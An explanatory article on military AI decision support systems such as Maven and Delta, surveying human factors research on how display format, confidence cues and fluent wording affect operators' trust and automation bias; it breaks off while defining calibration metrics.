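# Interface design in military decision support: how wording and display shape operators' trust in AI

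## What does a military decision support system show its operator, and when is trust in it well placed?

A military decision support system is software that informs or recommends a decision that a person then makes. It takes in satellite images, drone video, radar tracks, intercepted signals and written reports, and produces output a person can act on, such as a warning, a marked map, a list of targets, a draft plan or a paragraph of text. The operator is the person who reads that output, such as a member of a radar console crew or an officer on a commander's staff.

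Armed forces have used decision support software for decades. The older systems mostly apply fixed rules and give the same output every time for the same input. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of calculating an aircraft's range from its speed and fuel. An operator who doubts the answer can redo the sum. The newer systems use machine learning, which extracts statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and how they get from input to output is often hard to follow. An operator can't redo the work of a model that has scanned thousands of images in the course of a shift. The operator therefore relies on trust, and much of what shapes that trust is on the screen, including the wording, the layout, the colour of a box and the tone of a reply.

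Nadibaidze and colleagues caution that the word "support" implies that the software helps, and they point to many cases where the software seems to weaken the human role instead.

### What appears on the screen

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) sorts the uses that vendors and governments propose for these systems into situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction. A single product often does all three. Operators' displays are easier to sort because the same few formats recur.

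The simplest thing a military decision support system shows its operator is an alert, a notice that something needs attention. Palantir, the American data company behind much of the software in this section, has published demonstrations in which an alert about enemy activity triggers every later step, according to NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests*. The absence of an alert matters too, because operators tend to assume it means nothing needs attention.

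A labelled map shows the operator every object with a name already attached. The US military's main platform of this kind is Maven Smart System. Its computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, pick out possible targets in live satellite and drone video, and the screen shows each one in a yellow box, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Ukraine's battle management system, Delta, has a module called Vezha that finds and marks Russian equipment in satellite images, drone video and radio signals, according to 24 Канал's *Україна залучить ШІ до прогнозування ударів російських дронів*.

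Delta began mostly as a digital map on which personnel entered Russian positions and movements. TechRadar's *Ukraine almost killed the platform that now coordinates its drone war* recounts that these entries were poorly verified, and wrong ones accumulated until commanders struggled to tell which of the reported vehicles were really there. If a map uses the same symbol for true and false entries, operators can't tell them apart from the map alone.

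A ranked list can order targets or the means of striking them. Georgia Tech notes, in presenting an article by its international relations scholar Jon Lindsay, that the US military has used Maven with the language model Claude (an AI system that produces text in answer to text) to prioritise targets in Iran and Venezuela. Once a Maven user has selected a target, an algorithm proposes and ranks the assets that could strike it, and the user can compare them on time to strike, distance and fuel. A ranking alone does not show how far apart the entries are, so the list looks the same whether the first two are nearly tied or the first is far ahead.

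A course of action is a proposed military plan, usually one of several that a staff puts to a commander. In the demonstrations NDTV describes, the assistant offers responses such as an airstrike or a ground team, then maps routes and assigns electronic jamming. Ukraine revealed its own planning system, Marichka, in July 2026. It should cut battle planning to minutes, according to *Ukraine's new Marichka AI targets the one layer of its war stack* (Amir, 2026).

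In a chat interface, the operator types a question in ordinary language and gets prose back. In Palantir's demonstrations, the assistant suggests what type of enemy unit the analyst is probably looking at. CSIS describes one such workflow, from 2023, as an illustration of planned features, so it is better evidence of what the maker wanted operators to see than of what they see now. US Army recruiters already have a more modest chatbot, named Staff Sgt. Star. They can ask it which waiver an applicant needs, and it draws its reply from a curated set of approved Army procedures, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

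Text from a language model also reaches people who don't use the model themselves. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"* relays a BBC report that language models in Maven helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors. A superior who reads such a report is also an operator, though an indirect one, and sees less of the underlying evidence than the analyst did.

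### The systems in use in late 2026

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, extrapolating from 20,000 in May 2025 based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, including the reserves. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some 5,500 Marines had used it in a single month that summer, and that defence officials say the system takes in about 6 million pages of text a day.

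NATO allies are divided about Maven. NATO announced in June that its own version had reached full technical and operational readiness, but Germany and France have not adopted the system for their national forces, according to TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*. *Poland is bringing Palantir into every military branch* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Poland has given Palantir a $300 million contract for the system.

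Maven started as an intelligence tool but is also spreading to other kinds of work. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September that it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems and that the department was finding uses for it in logistics, readiness and budgeting (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*). In each new use, the interface is familiar, but users have no record of it being right for that job.

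CSIS does not offer enough evidence for its conclusion that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". Its most striking figure comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had drawn on more than 2,000 staff. That figure measures output per person, not how often the 20 people accepted a wrong label.

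Maven's language model changed during 2026. It had been Anthropic's Claude until a dispute over contractual limits on Claude's use, after which the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Accounts differ on when the switch happened. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In October, people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the department had still been using Claude a week earlier, and several said that it was embedded in Maven; the Pentagon replied that it had now stopped using Claude (MyJoyOnline, *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*). Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the same month that the switch had had no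 operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*) and named models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia as the replacements (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*).

Changing the model behind a platform matters for trust because what an analyst had learned about where Claude's summaries tended to go wrong may not hold for its successors. Michael said Maven users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" and found xAI's Grok "way faster". Users can tell right away whether they like a model and how fast it is, but they need much longer to find out how accurate it is.

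General-purpose chatbots reach far more people than Maven does. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial language models, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and is intended for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reports that the portal had almost 1.7 million users by July. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that ChatGPT and Grok were added on 31 August, with clearance for sensitive but unclassified material. The Pentagon expects its version of ChatGPT to be used for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring a product into the office unless they have run it through AI at least once.

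Ukraine's Delta has more than 200,000 users, and the defence minister approved it for every level of the armed forces in August 2025. The defence ministry also has a model ready to forecast Russian drone attacks. Journalists expect it to be added to Delta, but the ministry has not confirmed this. Germany is set to become the first NATO country to adopt Delta, though without access to Ukraine's combat data (Mukhina, 2026, *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA*).

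Much less is public about Israeli and Chinese systems. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, name two Israeli systems, Gospel and Lavender, which the military has used in Gaza to recommend targets and to search databases of suspected combatants. Outsiders know them mainly through press reports, which disagree about how operators worked with them. For China, Probasco and colleagues rely on a 2021 study by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, which found that the People's Liberation Army had asked suppliers for decision-making software for battalion and company commanders, and that a firm called StarSee was marketing a "Real-time Combat Intelligence Guidance System". These findings don't establish whether Chinese units use such a system today.

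### Trust, reliance and the errors between them

Most of the vocabulary for this subject comes from two papers in the study of industrial and aviation automation. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse, in which people rely on automation too much, from disuse, in which they neglect automation that would help them. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See treated trust as one of the main influences on both errors. They argued that designers should aim for appropriate reliance, which sometimes means reducing trust.

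Trust is an attitude, the degree to which an operator expects a system to be right or useful, while reliance is whether the operator follows its output. The two often occur together, but not always. A radar operator with ten seconds to act may follow advice that she doubts, and staff who must run every document through AI will use it whatever they think of it. Benk and Sokol (2026) observe in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers accept this distinction but largely ignore it in their measurements, because they count how often users follow the system's output and treat the count as evidence of both trust and reliance. A study that reports a rise in trust may therefore have recorded only a change in behaviour.

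Trust calibration is the match between an operator's trust and the system's reliability in the specific case at hand. Lee and See distinguished calibration in general from resolution, which is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in what the automation can do.

Operators can trust a system too much in two ways. An example from Probasco and colleagues, a model that has learned to find flooded buildings in overhead images of Houston, illustrates both. Answer-level overestimation is believing a particular output more likely to be correct than it is. An operator looking at Houston makes this mistake if they take the label "flooded" on a roof as near certain when the model is right about such roofs only two times in three (an invented figure). Scope-level overestimation is believing a system competent at tasks for which nobody built or tested it. Another operator makes this mistake if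 they expect the model to work as well on a German town, where the landscape looks quite different. A percentage beside the label might help the first operator, but it could make things worse for the second because it would be based on images of Houston.

A tool's scope is easy to judge when it does only one thing. Probasco and colleagues mention software that works out from an image which areas a sniper at a given point could see, and few people would ask it about enemy morale. The limits of a chatbot's scope are not visible in this way.

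Two kinds of error occur when operators' trust in a system doesn't match its reliability. Automation bias means following wrong machine advice, or failing to notice or act on something because the machine gave no alert. Kahn and colleagues use the standard terms for these, errors of commission and errors of omission. Algorithm aversion means rejecting correct machine advice, or preferring a human source that is no better, and it can persist even when people have evidence that the algorithm is more reliable.

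| | Operator follows the advice | Operator rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Sound reliance | Algorithm aversion |
| **Advice is wrong** | Automation bias | Error caught |

Errors of omission fit the table if a screen with no alert counts as the advice "nothing here". Bias and aversion show up as patterns over many decisions, so the labels are crude when applied to a single case. Someone who follows a system that is nearly always right has not obviously reasoned badly if it is wrong once.

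### Why the right average is not enough

An operator can err by following a bad recommendation or by discarding a good one. If a hypothetical system gives 100 recommendations and 90 are right, an operator who follows them all makes 10 errors, all of the first kind.

Suppose the system makes 100 recommendations, 90 good and 10 bad, and the operator, having heard that it is imperfect, rejects 20 at random. On average, the operator rejects 18 good recommendations and 2 bad ones, and still follows the other 8 bad ones. That makes 26 errors, compared with 10 if the operator had followed every recommendation.

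An operator who agrees with a system exactly as often as it is right can still make more errors than one who never questions it. Suppose a system is right in 90 of 100 recommendations and the operator rejects 10 at random. On average, the operator discards 9 good recommendations and catches 1 bad one. The operator also accepts the other 9 bad recommendations, making 18 errors in total, compared with 10 for accepting everything.

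| Operator's policy | Bad advice followed | Good advice discarded | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows all 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Rejects 10 at random | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Rejects 20 at random | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Rejects 20, including 8 of the 10 bad ones | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Rejects exactly the 10 bad ones | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth operator is quite good at spotting bad advice but still makes more errors in total than the one who follows everything. Whether that is a worse result depends on how harmful each error is. Striking the wrong building and missing a chance to hit a launcher differ in both law and consequence. Suppose following a bad recommendation is *c* times as harmful as discarding a good one. The fourth operator's total harm is then 2*c* + 12, against 10*c* for following everything, so the fourth operator does better when *c* is above 1.5. For the operator who rejects 20 at random,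 the total is 8*c* + 18, which is lower than 10*c* only when *c* is above 9. But at that point rejecting all 100 is better still, so rejecting at random is never the best policy.

The same arithmetic gives a rule for a single recommendation. If the chance that it is wrong is *p*, following it has an expected loss of *pc* and rejecting it has an expected loss of 1 − *p*. Rejecting it is therefore better when *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *c*). If *c* is 4, the operator should reject any recommendation with more than a one-in-five chance of being wrong. An operator who knows only that the system is right 90% of the time has to use a *p* of 0.1 for every recommendation, and so will follow all of them or none. To do better, the operator needs information about which recommendations are more likely to be wrong, from the display, another sensor or experience.

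The example also complicates a claim by Kahn and colleagues, who hold that strong automation bias rules out algorithm aversion, though weak bias does not imply aversion. This seems right as a description of attitudes but fits error counts less well. The operator who rejects 20 recommendations at random follows 8 of the 10 bad ones and rejects 18 good ones. That operator would look biased to a researcher who counted the bad recommendations followed, and averse to one who counted the good recommendations rejected.

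Operators can still trust a more accurate system when it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with aids that were consistently very accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An operator whose system is right 99 times in 100 has fewer bad recommendations to follow, but gets almost no practice at recognising them.

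Calibrating trust assumes that someone can eventually mark each recommendation right or wrong. That is reasonable when the system draws a yellow box around a suspected missile launcher, since the vehicle inside either is one or is not. Benk and Sokol argue that calibration works for such well-defined, "small-world" problems, but that researchers have stretched it to "large-world" problems, where the goals and possible outcomes are partly unknown. Their example is a hiker whose software correctly recommends the shorter path. The path has no shelter, a storm breaks, and the hiker slips and is hurt. The software was right about the distance, but distance turned out not to be the most important consideration.

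Most courses of action are of this kind, and so are forecasts of what an enemy will do. Probasco and colleagues would accept predictions that rest on well-understood physics, such as where a ballistic missile will land, but would scrutinize other predictions more closely, because some uncertainty about human choices remains however much data a system has. Even the outcome shows little about whether a plan was the best choice, because a commander who picks one of three plans never learns how the other two would have gone. An operator can sensibly trust more modest claims in such a plan, such as that the fuel figures add up and that the bridge on the route is still standing.

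## Does the form of a display change how far operators follow it?

Software that has classified a radar contact as an enemy aircraft can report the situation ("hostile") or propose an action ("engage"). Both may be based on the same data and be equally accurate, but people cope better with a wrong report than with a wrong proposal. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, have compared the two since at least 1990, using displays of symbols, numbers and short fixed messages.

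### Reporting a situation and recommending an action

In *Status or Recommendation* (1990), William Crocoll and Bruce Coury had people identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them in a simulated air defence task. One group saw how an imperfect decision aid identified each aircraft, a second saw only the action it recommended, a third saw both, and a control group worked unaided. When the aid was right, every aided group performed better than the control group. When it was wrong, performance fell least among the people who saw only identifications.

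Pilots in icy conditions show the same pattern. Ice can form on an aircraft's wings or tailplane, and the resulting stalls require nearly opposite responses. If the wings stall, the pilot should lower the nose and add power, but if the tailplane stalls, the pilot should pull back and raise the flaps. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested a status display that showed where the ice was and a command display that told the pilot what to do. Nine pilots used each display and nine had no aid, and each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Correct information from either display helped pilots handle the ice better. Incorrect information made them perform worse than the pilots with no aid, especially with the command display and when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

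The previous study had only nine pilots per group, but a military targeting task gave a similar result. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman had 18 participants choose which friendly unit should engage which enemy. One aid only organised the information relevant to the choice. Three others made recommendations, ranging from a ranked list of pairings to a single best one. The aids were right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other. At 80%, wrong output reduced accuracy more with all three recommending aids than with the information aid. At 60%, the information aid's errors also reduced accuracy.

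The ranked list is the display most relevant to current systems, since Maven also ranks the assets that could strike a target. In this experiment, the list didn't protect people from a wrong ranking, even though it showed them alternatives to consider.

A wrong recommendation can do more harm than a wrong status report based on the same mistake, because a status report leaves the pilot to work out the response. Suppose the ice is on the tailplane but the aid identifies it as wing ice. To respond to a report of "wing ice", the pilot has to recall what wing ice does to an aircraft. If the control column is jerking in a way that suggests tailplane ice, the pilot has a chance to notice that the report doesn't match the aircraft's behavior.

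An instruction such as "lower the nose, add power" doesn't describe the aircraft's condition, so the pilot can't compare it directly with the feel of the controls. To check it, the pilot has to guess the diagnosis behind it, recall the signs of that condition and look for them, which takes much longer than obeying. After acting, a pilot who believes the wings are iced expects a particular response from the aircraft and may notice if it doesn't come, whereas one who has only followed an instruction has less reason to expect any particular response.

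Recommendations can also be wrong in more ways. For example, if a hypothetical system identified the situation correctly 90% of the time, and its rule for choosing actions suited 95% of those cases, its recommendations would be soundly based only 85.5% of the time (0.90 × 0.95). The researchers decided when each aid would be wrong, so the experiments didn't measure this extra source of error and may understate the risk of recommendations in the field.

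The broadest test of this pattern is *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), a meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues that pooled 18 experiments. As automation took over more of a task, people performed better when it worked but worse when it failed. Failure was most likely to harm performance when the automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions.

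A recommendation can still be better than a status display if the aid is accurate enough. Suppose that, compared with a status display, a recommendation raises the share of good decisions by *g* when the aid is right and lowers it by *l* when the aid is wrong. The recommendation then produces more good decisions on average if the aid's accuracy is above *l*/(*g* + *l*). With a gain of 2 percentage points and a loss of 20, the break-even accuracy is about 91%. Counting the time a recommendation saves would lower that threshold, and giving extra weight to fatal mistakes would raise it.

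*Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025) tested recommendations separately from additional information about the options, which earlier studies had usually combined. Participants chose uncrewed vehicles for missions with the help of a system that was sometimes wrong. As in earlier work, recommendations made their choices faster and more accurate overall, but made them worse at telling when the system's information was inaccurate. The additional information improved accuracy only when a recommendation came with it, so removing the recommendation and leaving the data on the screen may not solve the problem.

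Another option is to show the recommendation alongside the circumstances that bear on it. Rovira studied this with other colleagues in *Displaying Contextual Information Reduces the Costs of Imperfect Decision Automation* (2014), using the rapid reassignment of surveillance aircraft and other intelligence assets. The idea was that operators who can see the relevant mission factors can judge whether the algorithm is working from suitable data. As the title states, displaying this information reduced the harm from wrong recommendations.

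Status and recommendation are also harder to separate in combat than in a laboratory. Under some rules of engagement, "hostile" comes close to meaning "fire". A box around a vehicle in a video is formally a status report, but it also directs the operator's attention. In *Target Cuing in Visual Search* (1999), Michelle Yeh, Christopher Wickens and Jacob Seagull had people look for targets hidden in terrain while a display pointed to some of them. The cues helped people find the targets they expected but made them more likely to miss unexpected ones elsewhere in the scene. The equivalent error for a Maven user would be to overlook an unmarked launcher because another vehicle has a yellow box around it.

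### Putting reliability on the screen

Showing a percentage with each recommendation is the most obvious way to help an operator pick out the bad ones, but a radar screen may hold dozens of contacts, and reading that many numbers takes time.

In *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task*, Finger and Bisantz (2002) degraded or blended the icons for hostile and friendly radar contacts, so that an uncertain contact looked less distinctly like either. Participants first sorted and ranked five sets of these icons, and could put them in order of uncertainty. Finger and Bisantz then used three of the sets in a task where people decided whether contacts were hostile or friendly. Some people saw degraded icons alone, some saw them with probabilities, and some saw ordinary icons with probabilities. Those with only the degraded icons did as well as the others on some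 measures and better on the rest.

A follow-up by Bisantz and colleagues, *Displaying uncertainty* (2005), found few differences in performance between display formats. People did better when the display distinguished finer degrees of uncertainty, and they used non-numeric displays in much the same way as numeric ones. So how finely a display grades uncertainty seems to matter more than whether it uses a number or a faded symbol. A coarse label such as "medium confidence" could cover both recommendations that an operator should follow and ones they should reject.

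The strongest evidence that confidence displays change behaviour comes from a second icing experiment, McGuirl and Sarter (2006), *Supporting trust calibration and effective use*. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator with a neural network as their decision aid. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its diagnosis. The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy better. They were also more likely to reverse their initial response when it wasn't working, so the display helped even after they had accepted or rejected the advice.

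This success depended on the displayed confidence tending to be lower when the aid was wrong. If a network shows the same confidence for wrong diagnoses as for correct ones, updating the display every second won't help the pilot spot the errors, and it could give the pilot another reason to believe them.

Infantry may have to decide only whether to fire at one person. A rifle-mounted combat identification system sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it. If there is no answer, the target may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder is missing or broken. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises three Canadian experiments on how people use such a device.

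Those experiments needed a measure of over-reliance that went beyond counting agreement, and the researchers took one from signal detection theory. The theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well someone tells enemies from friends, from response bias, which is how readily they fire. It also gives the best threshold for firing. The soldier should fire when what they see is at least β times as likely to come from an enemy as from a non-enemy, where

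β = [P(non-enemy) / P(enemy)] × [cost of firing on a non-enemy / cost of sparing an enemy].

Both probabilities apply after the device has failed to get an answer. Suppose that 80% of targets that don't answer are enemies, and that firing on a non-enemy is four times as bad as sparing an enemy. Then β is (0.2/0.8) × 4 = 1, and the soldier should fire if the visual evidence favours "enemy" at all. If only 60% of silent targets are enemies, β rises to about 2.7, and the soldier should wait for much better evidence. Someone who uses the same threshold in both situations relies on the device too much in one or too little in the other. The researchers could detect either error by comparing a participant's actual threshold with the best one.

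The first Canadian experiment found that people had trouble estimating the device's reliability for themselves. Their beliefs about its reliability correlated with their trust, and their trust correlated with their reliance, but their beliefs and reliance were not highly correlated. Telling participants the true reliability led to appropriate trust and reliance. The next experiment varied how the device was activated and the form of its feedback. These changes affected people's trust but generally not their reliance, so a study that judges a display only by questionnaire may not show whether the display changes reliance.

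The last of the three varied how the display presented reliability. Heather Neyedli, Justin Hollands and Greg Jamieson, who published this line of work as *Beyond Identity* in 2011, compared a graphic that degraded as reliability fell with one that showed reliability as a proportion. They also compared showing reliability together with the identification to showing it separately. Bryant reports that the degrading graphic increased sensitivity and that showing the two together produced more appropriate reliance.

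This result is compatible with Bisantz and colleagues' finding that format matters little. A soldier with only a moment to decide may never look at a separate reliability gauge, however well designed, while people with time to read the whole display can get the same information wherever it appears. Tactical maps now raise the same issue. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* describes two ways of showing doubt about targets that software has identified: a label on the map, and a dot that gives details when the user hovers over it. The dot keeps the map clear, but an operator has to suspect a problem before looking for the details. The paper provides a repeatable simulation for comparing such designs.

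Few of these studies test soldiers. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 US military police soldiers took part in live-fire scenarios with M16 rifles and a combat identification system that was right either 100% or 60% of the time. They wore goggles that let through different amounts of light. Both the goggles and the system's reliability significantly affected their performance. The experiment was unusually realistic, but it varied the system's reliability and not how the system presented its answers, so it can't show which display soldiers would use best.

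In another experiment in the Canadian project, 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village and decided whom to engage, with no automated aid. Before each block of 12 encounters, they read a short on-screen description, which in some blocks warned of a general threat. The warning made them marginally more likely to identify a friend or neutral as hostile and didn't significantly improve their detection of real enemies. On-screen text can apparently shift a soldier's readiness to fire before any target appears.

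### Faith in realistic displays

People who can choose their displays often pick realistic ones. Harvey Smallman and Mark St. John argued in *Naïve Realism* (2005) that this preference rests on a mistaken belief that vision gives people a full and accurate picture of a scene with little effort. People therefore expect a lifelike display to do the same. But they take in only a small part of a scene at once and misjudge much of what they see, especially distances. Realistic displays reproduce these difficulties, which more abstract displays can remove.

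The problem is clearest in three-dimensional views. Because a screen is flat, each point in a perspective view of the sky could represent any position along a line. An aircraft drawn at that point might be low and near or high and far away. A plain overhead map with the altitude printed beside each aircraft is less attractive but avoids this ambiguity.

Whether a two-dimensional or three-dimensional display works better depends on the task. St. John, Smallman and colleagues compared the two in *The Use of 2D and 3D Displays for Shape-Understanding Versus Relative-Position Tasks* (2001). Three-dimensional views helped people understand the shape of an object or a piece of terrain, for example to tell whether someone standing at one point could see another. Two-dimensional views were better for judging exact relative positions, such as which of two points was higher. A platoon leader looking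 for cover would therefore need a different view of the same area from an air defence officer judging the distance between two aircraft.

Realistic symbols have a similar weakness. Many warships look much alike, and so do many aircraft, so realistic symbols for them are harder to tell apart than abstract symbols designed to look different. Smallman and St. John reported that users still preferred the realistic ones.

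Expertise doesn't reliably correct the preference for detailed, realistic displays. In *Expertise, Spatial Ability and Intuition in the Use of Complex Visual Displays* (2007), Smallman and Mary Hegarty found that US Navy weather forecasters tended to put more on their maps than the task required. In *Choosing and Using Geospatial Displays* (2012), Hegarty, Smallman and Andrew Stull found that unnecessary detail on weather maps slowed people down, but that people still chose the more realistic maps about a third of the time.

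These studies measured which displays people preferred and how well they worked with them. They are weaker evidence about reliance, since none tested whether people followed wrong advice from a realistic display. But they do give a reason to distrust user approval, a common kind of evidence about military software. An officer may sincerely report that a three-dimensional battlefield view makes the situation clearer, yet read positions from it less accurately than from a map.

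### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Much of the evidence behind Lyell and Coiera's finding about consistently accurate aids goes back to an experiment by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants in a simplified flight simulation steered, managed fuel and supervised an automated engine monitor that sometimes missed faults. They caught 33% of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when it alternated between high and low.

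That experiment is more about the effect of constant reliability than of high reliability. When reliability was constant, it made little difference whether the monitor was right most of the time or only slightly more than half the time. Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo's later paper, *Automation-Induced Complacency for Monitoring Highly Reliable Systems* (2007), did find that monitoring got worse as reliability rose. Parasuraman and colleagues also found that people caught failures well when monitoring was their only job, which suggests that constant reliability mainly leads people to turn their attention elsewhere.

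Rare errors are harder to find, even when people have no machine to rely on. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people look for a target object in cluttered images. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. They gave up searching sooner after a long run of images without a target.

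Operators have some reason to check a more accurate system less. If an operator spends 30 seconds checking each of 1,000 recommendations, the checks take 500 minutes. If the system is 90% accurate, there are 100 errors to find, which works out to 5 minutes of checking per error. At 99% accuracy it is 50 minutes per error, and at 99.9% it is more than eight hours. An operator with other duties will check less, and on most days will be right to, but cannot tell the day with an error from the others.

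Wrong advice is especially damaging after an aid has been reliable. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015), people worked through several faults in a simulated industrial process with an aid that was always right. Then, without warning, the aid either disappeared or gave a wrong diagnosis. Losing the aid slowed people down and made them somewhat less accurate, but the wrong diagnosis reduced accuracy much more. On this evidence, an aid that gives no diagnosis when it is unsure would do less harm than one that always gives one.

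*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 (30%) were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got most of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong. Every radiologist saw the 10 correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much they contributed to the effect.

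Researchers disagree about how much a heavy workload contributes to automation bias. Lyell and Coiera's review linked the bias to cognitive load and to how complicated it is to verify the machine's answer. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* likewise lists a generally reliable system, several simultaneous tasks and the end of a shift as the conditions in which clinicians are least likely to catch errors. But when Lyell, Coiera and colleagues tested the idea in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), neither task complexity nor interruptions affected the number of automation bias errors, contrary to their expectations. Participants missed prescribing errors when the software gave no alert and acted on incorrect alerts, whether or not the task was complicated. A quieter command post may therefore help, but the evidence is too mixed to rely on it.

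The number of errors that get past an operator depends on how many the system makes and what share the operator catches, so a more accurate military system can be safer even if its operator becomes less attentive. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations at 90% accuracy and the operator catches 80% of the errors. Of the 100 errors, 20 get through. If accuracy rises to 99% and the less attentive operator catches only 30% of the errors, 7 of the 10 get through.

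The improvement would let more errors through only if the share that operators miss grew by a larger factor than the number of errors shrank. That can happen when the operator was very good to begin with. If they had caught 95% of the original 100 errors, only 5 would have got through, compared with 7 from the more accurate system. The improvement could also make things worse if the few remaining errors are more serious than the ones it removed, which a count does not show.

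The larger change is in how many errors the operator catches. In the first example, this falls from 80 per 1,000 recommendations before the upgrade to 3 afterwards. A force that still relies on human approval as its main safeguard has lost most of that safeguard without changing any procedure. Its overall results will have improved, so it has little reason to check for the loss.

Those results also depend on conditions staying the same. A machine learning system that meets an input unlike its training data may not visibly fail. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* points out that it can keep making confident predictions that a busy user doesn't question. For an armed force, the unfamiliar input could come from a new type of decoy, a different landscape or an enemy that has changed its tactics. Errors would then no longer be rare, but operators with long experience of the system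 would have learned not to expect them. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, write that appropriate reliance requires people to recalibrate their trust when a system's performance fluctuates or other sources contradict it.

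## Why do fluent answers seem more accurate than they are?

A pilot with a confidence display can see when the aid's diagnosis is uncertain. A language model also computes probabilities as it writes, but a chat window normally shows only the text, so the reader must judge from the wording how likely the answer is to be correct. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports the fullest test of how well people do this.

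The researchers recruited 301 American adults online, with a median age of 34. Each participant read a language model's answers and explanations for 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions of high-school to professional difficulty, and the small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. The researchers separately measured each model's internal confidence, which they did not show to participants. For multiple-choice questions, they used the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true".

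### Calibration and discrimination

Steyvers and colleagues scored both the participants' estimates and the models' internal confidence in two ways. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far confidence is from accuracy. To calculate it, sort the answers into bands by confidence, find the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of answers that were right, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

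ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × | average confidence in band *b* − share right in band *b* |

Here *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in band *b* and *N* is the total number of answers. A score of 0 is perfect.

The other measure, AUC (short for "area under the curve"), captures discrimination, which is how well someone tells right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

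AUC = (pairs where the right answer rates higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (all pairs of one right and one wrong answer)

A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Suppose an officer rates her confidence in each of ten answers. She gives 90% to six answers, four of them right, and 60% to the other four, two of them right. Her ECE is 0.6 × |0.90 − 0.67| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.50| = 0.18. Pairing each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher rating in 8 pairs and ties in 12. Ties count half, so her AUC is (8 + 6)/24, or 0.58.

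| Officer's ratings | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60%, as above | 0.18 | 0.58 |
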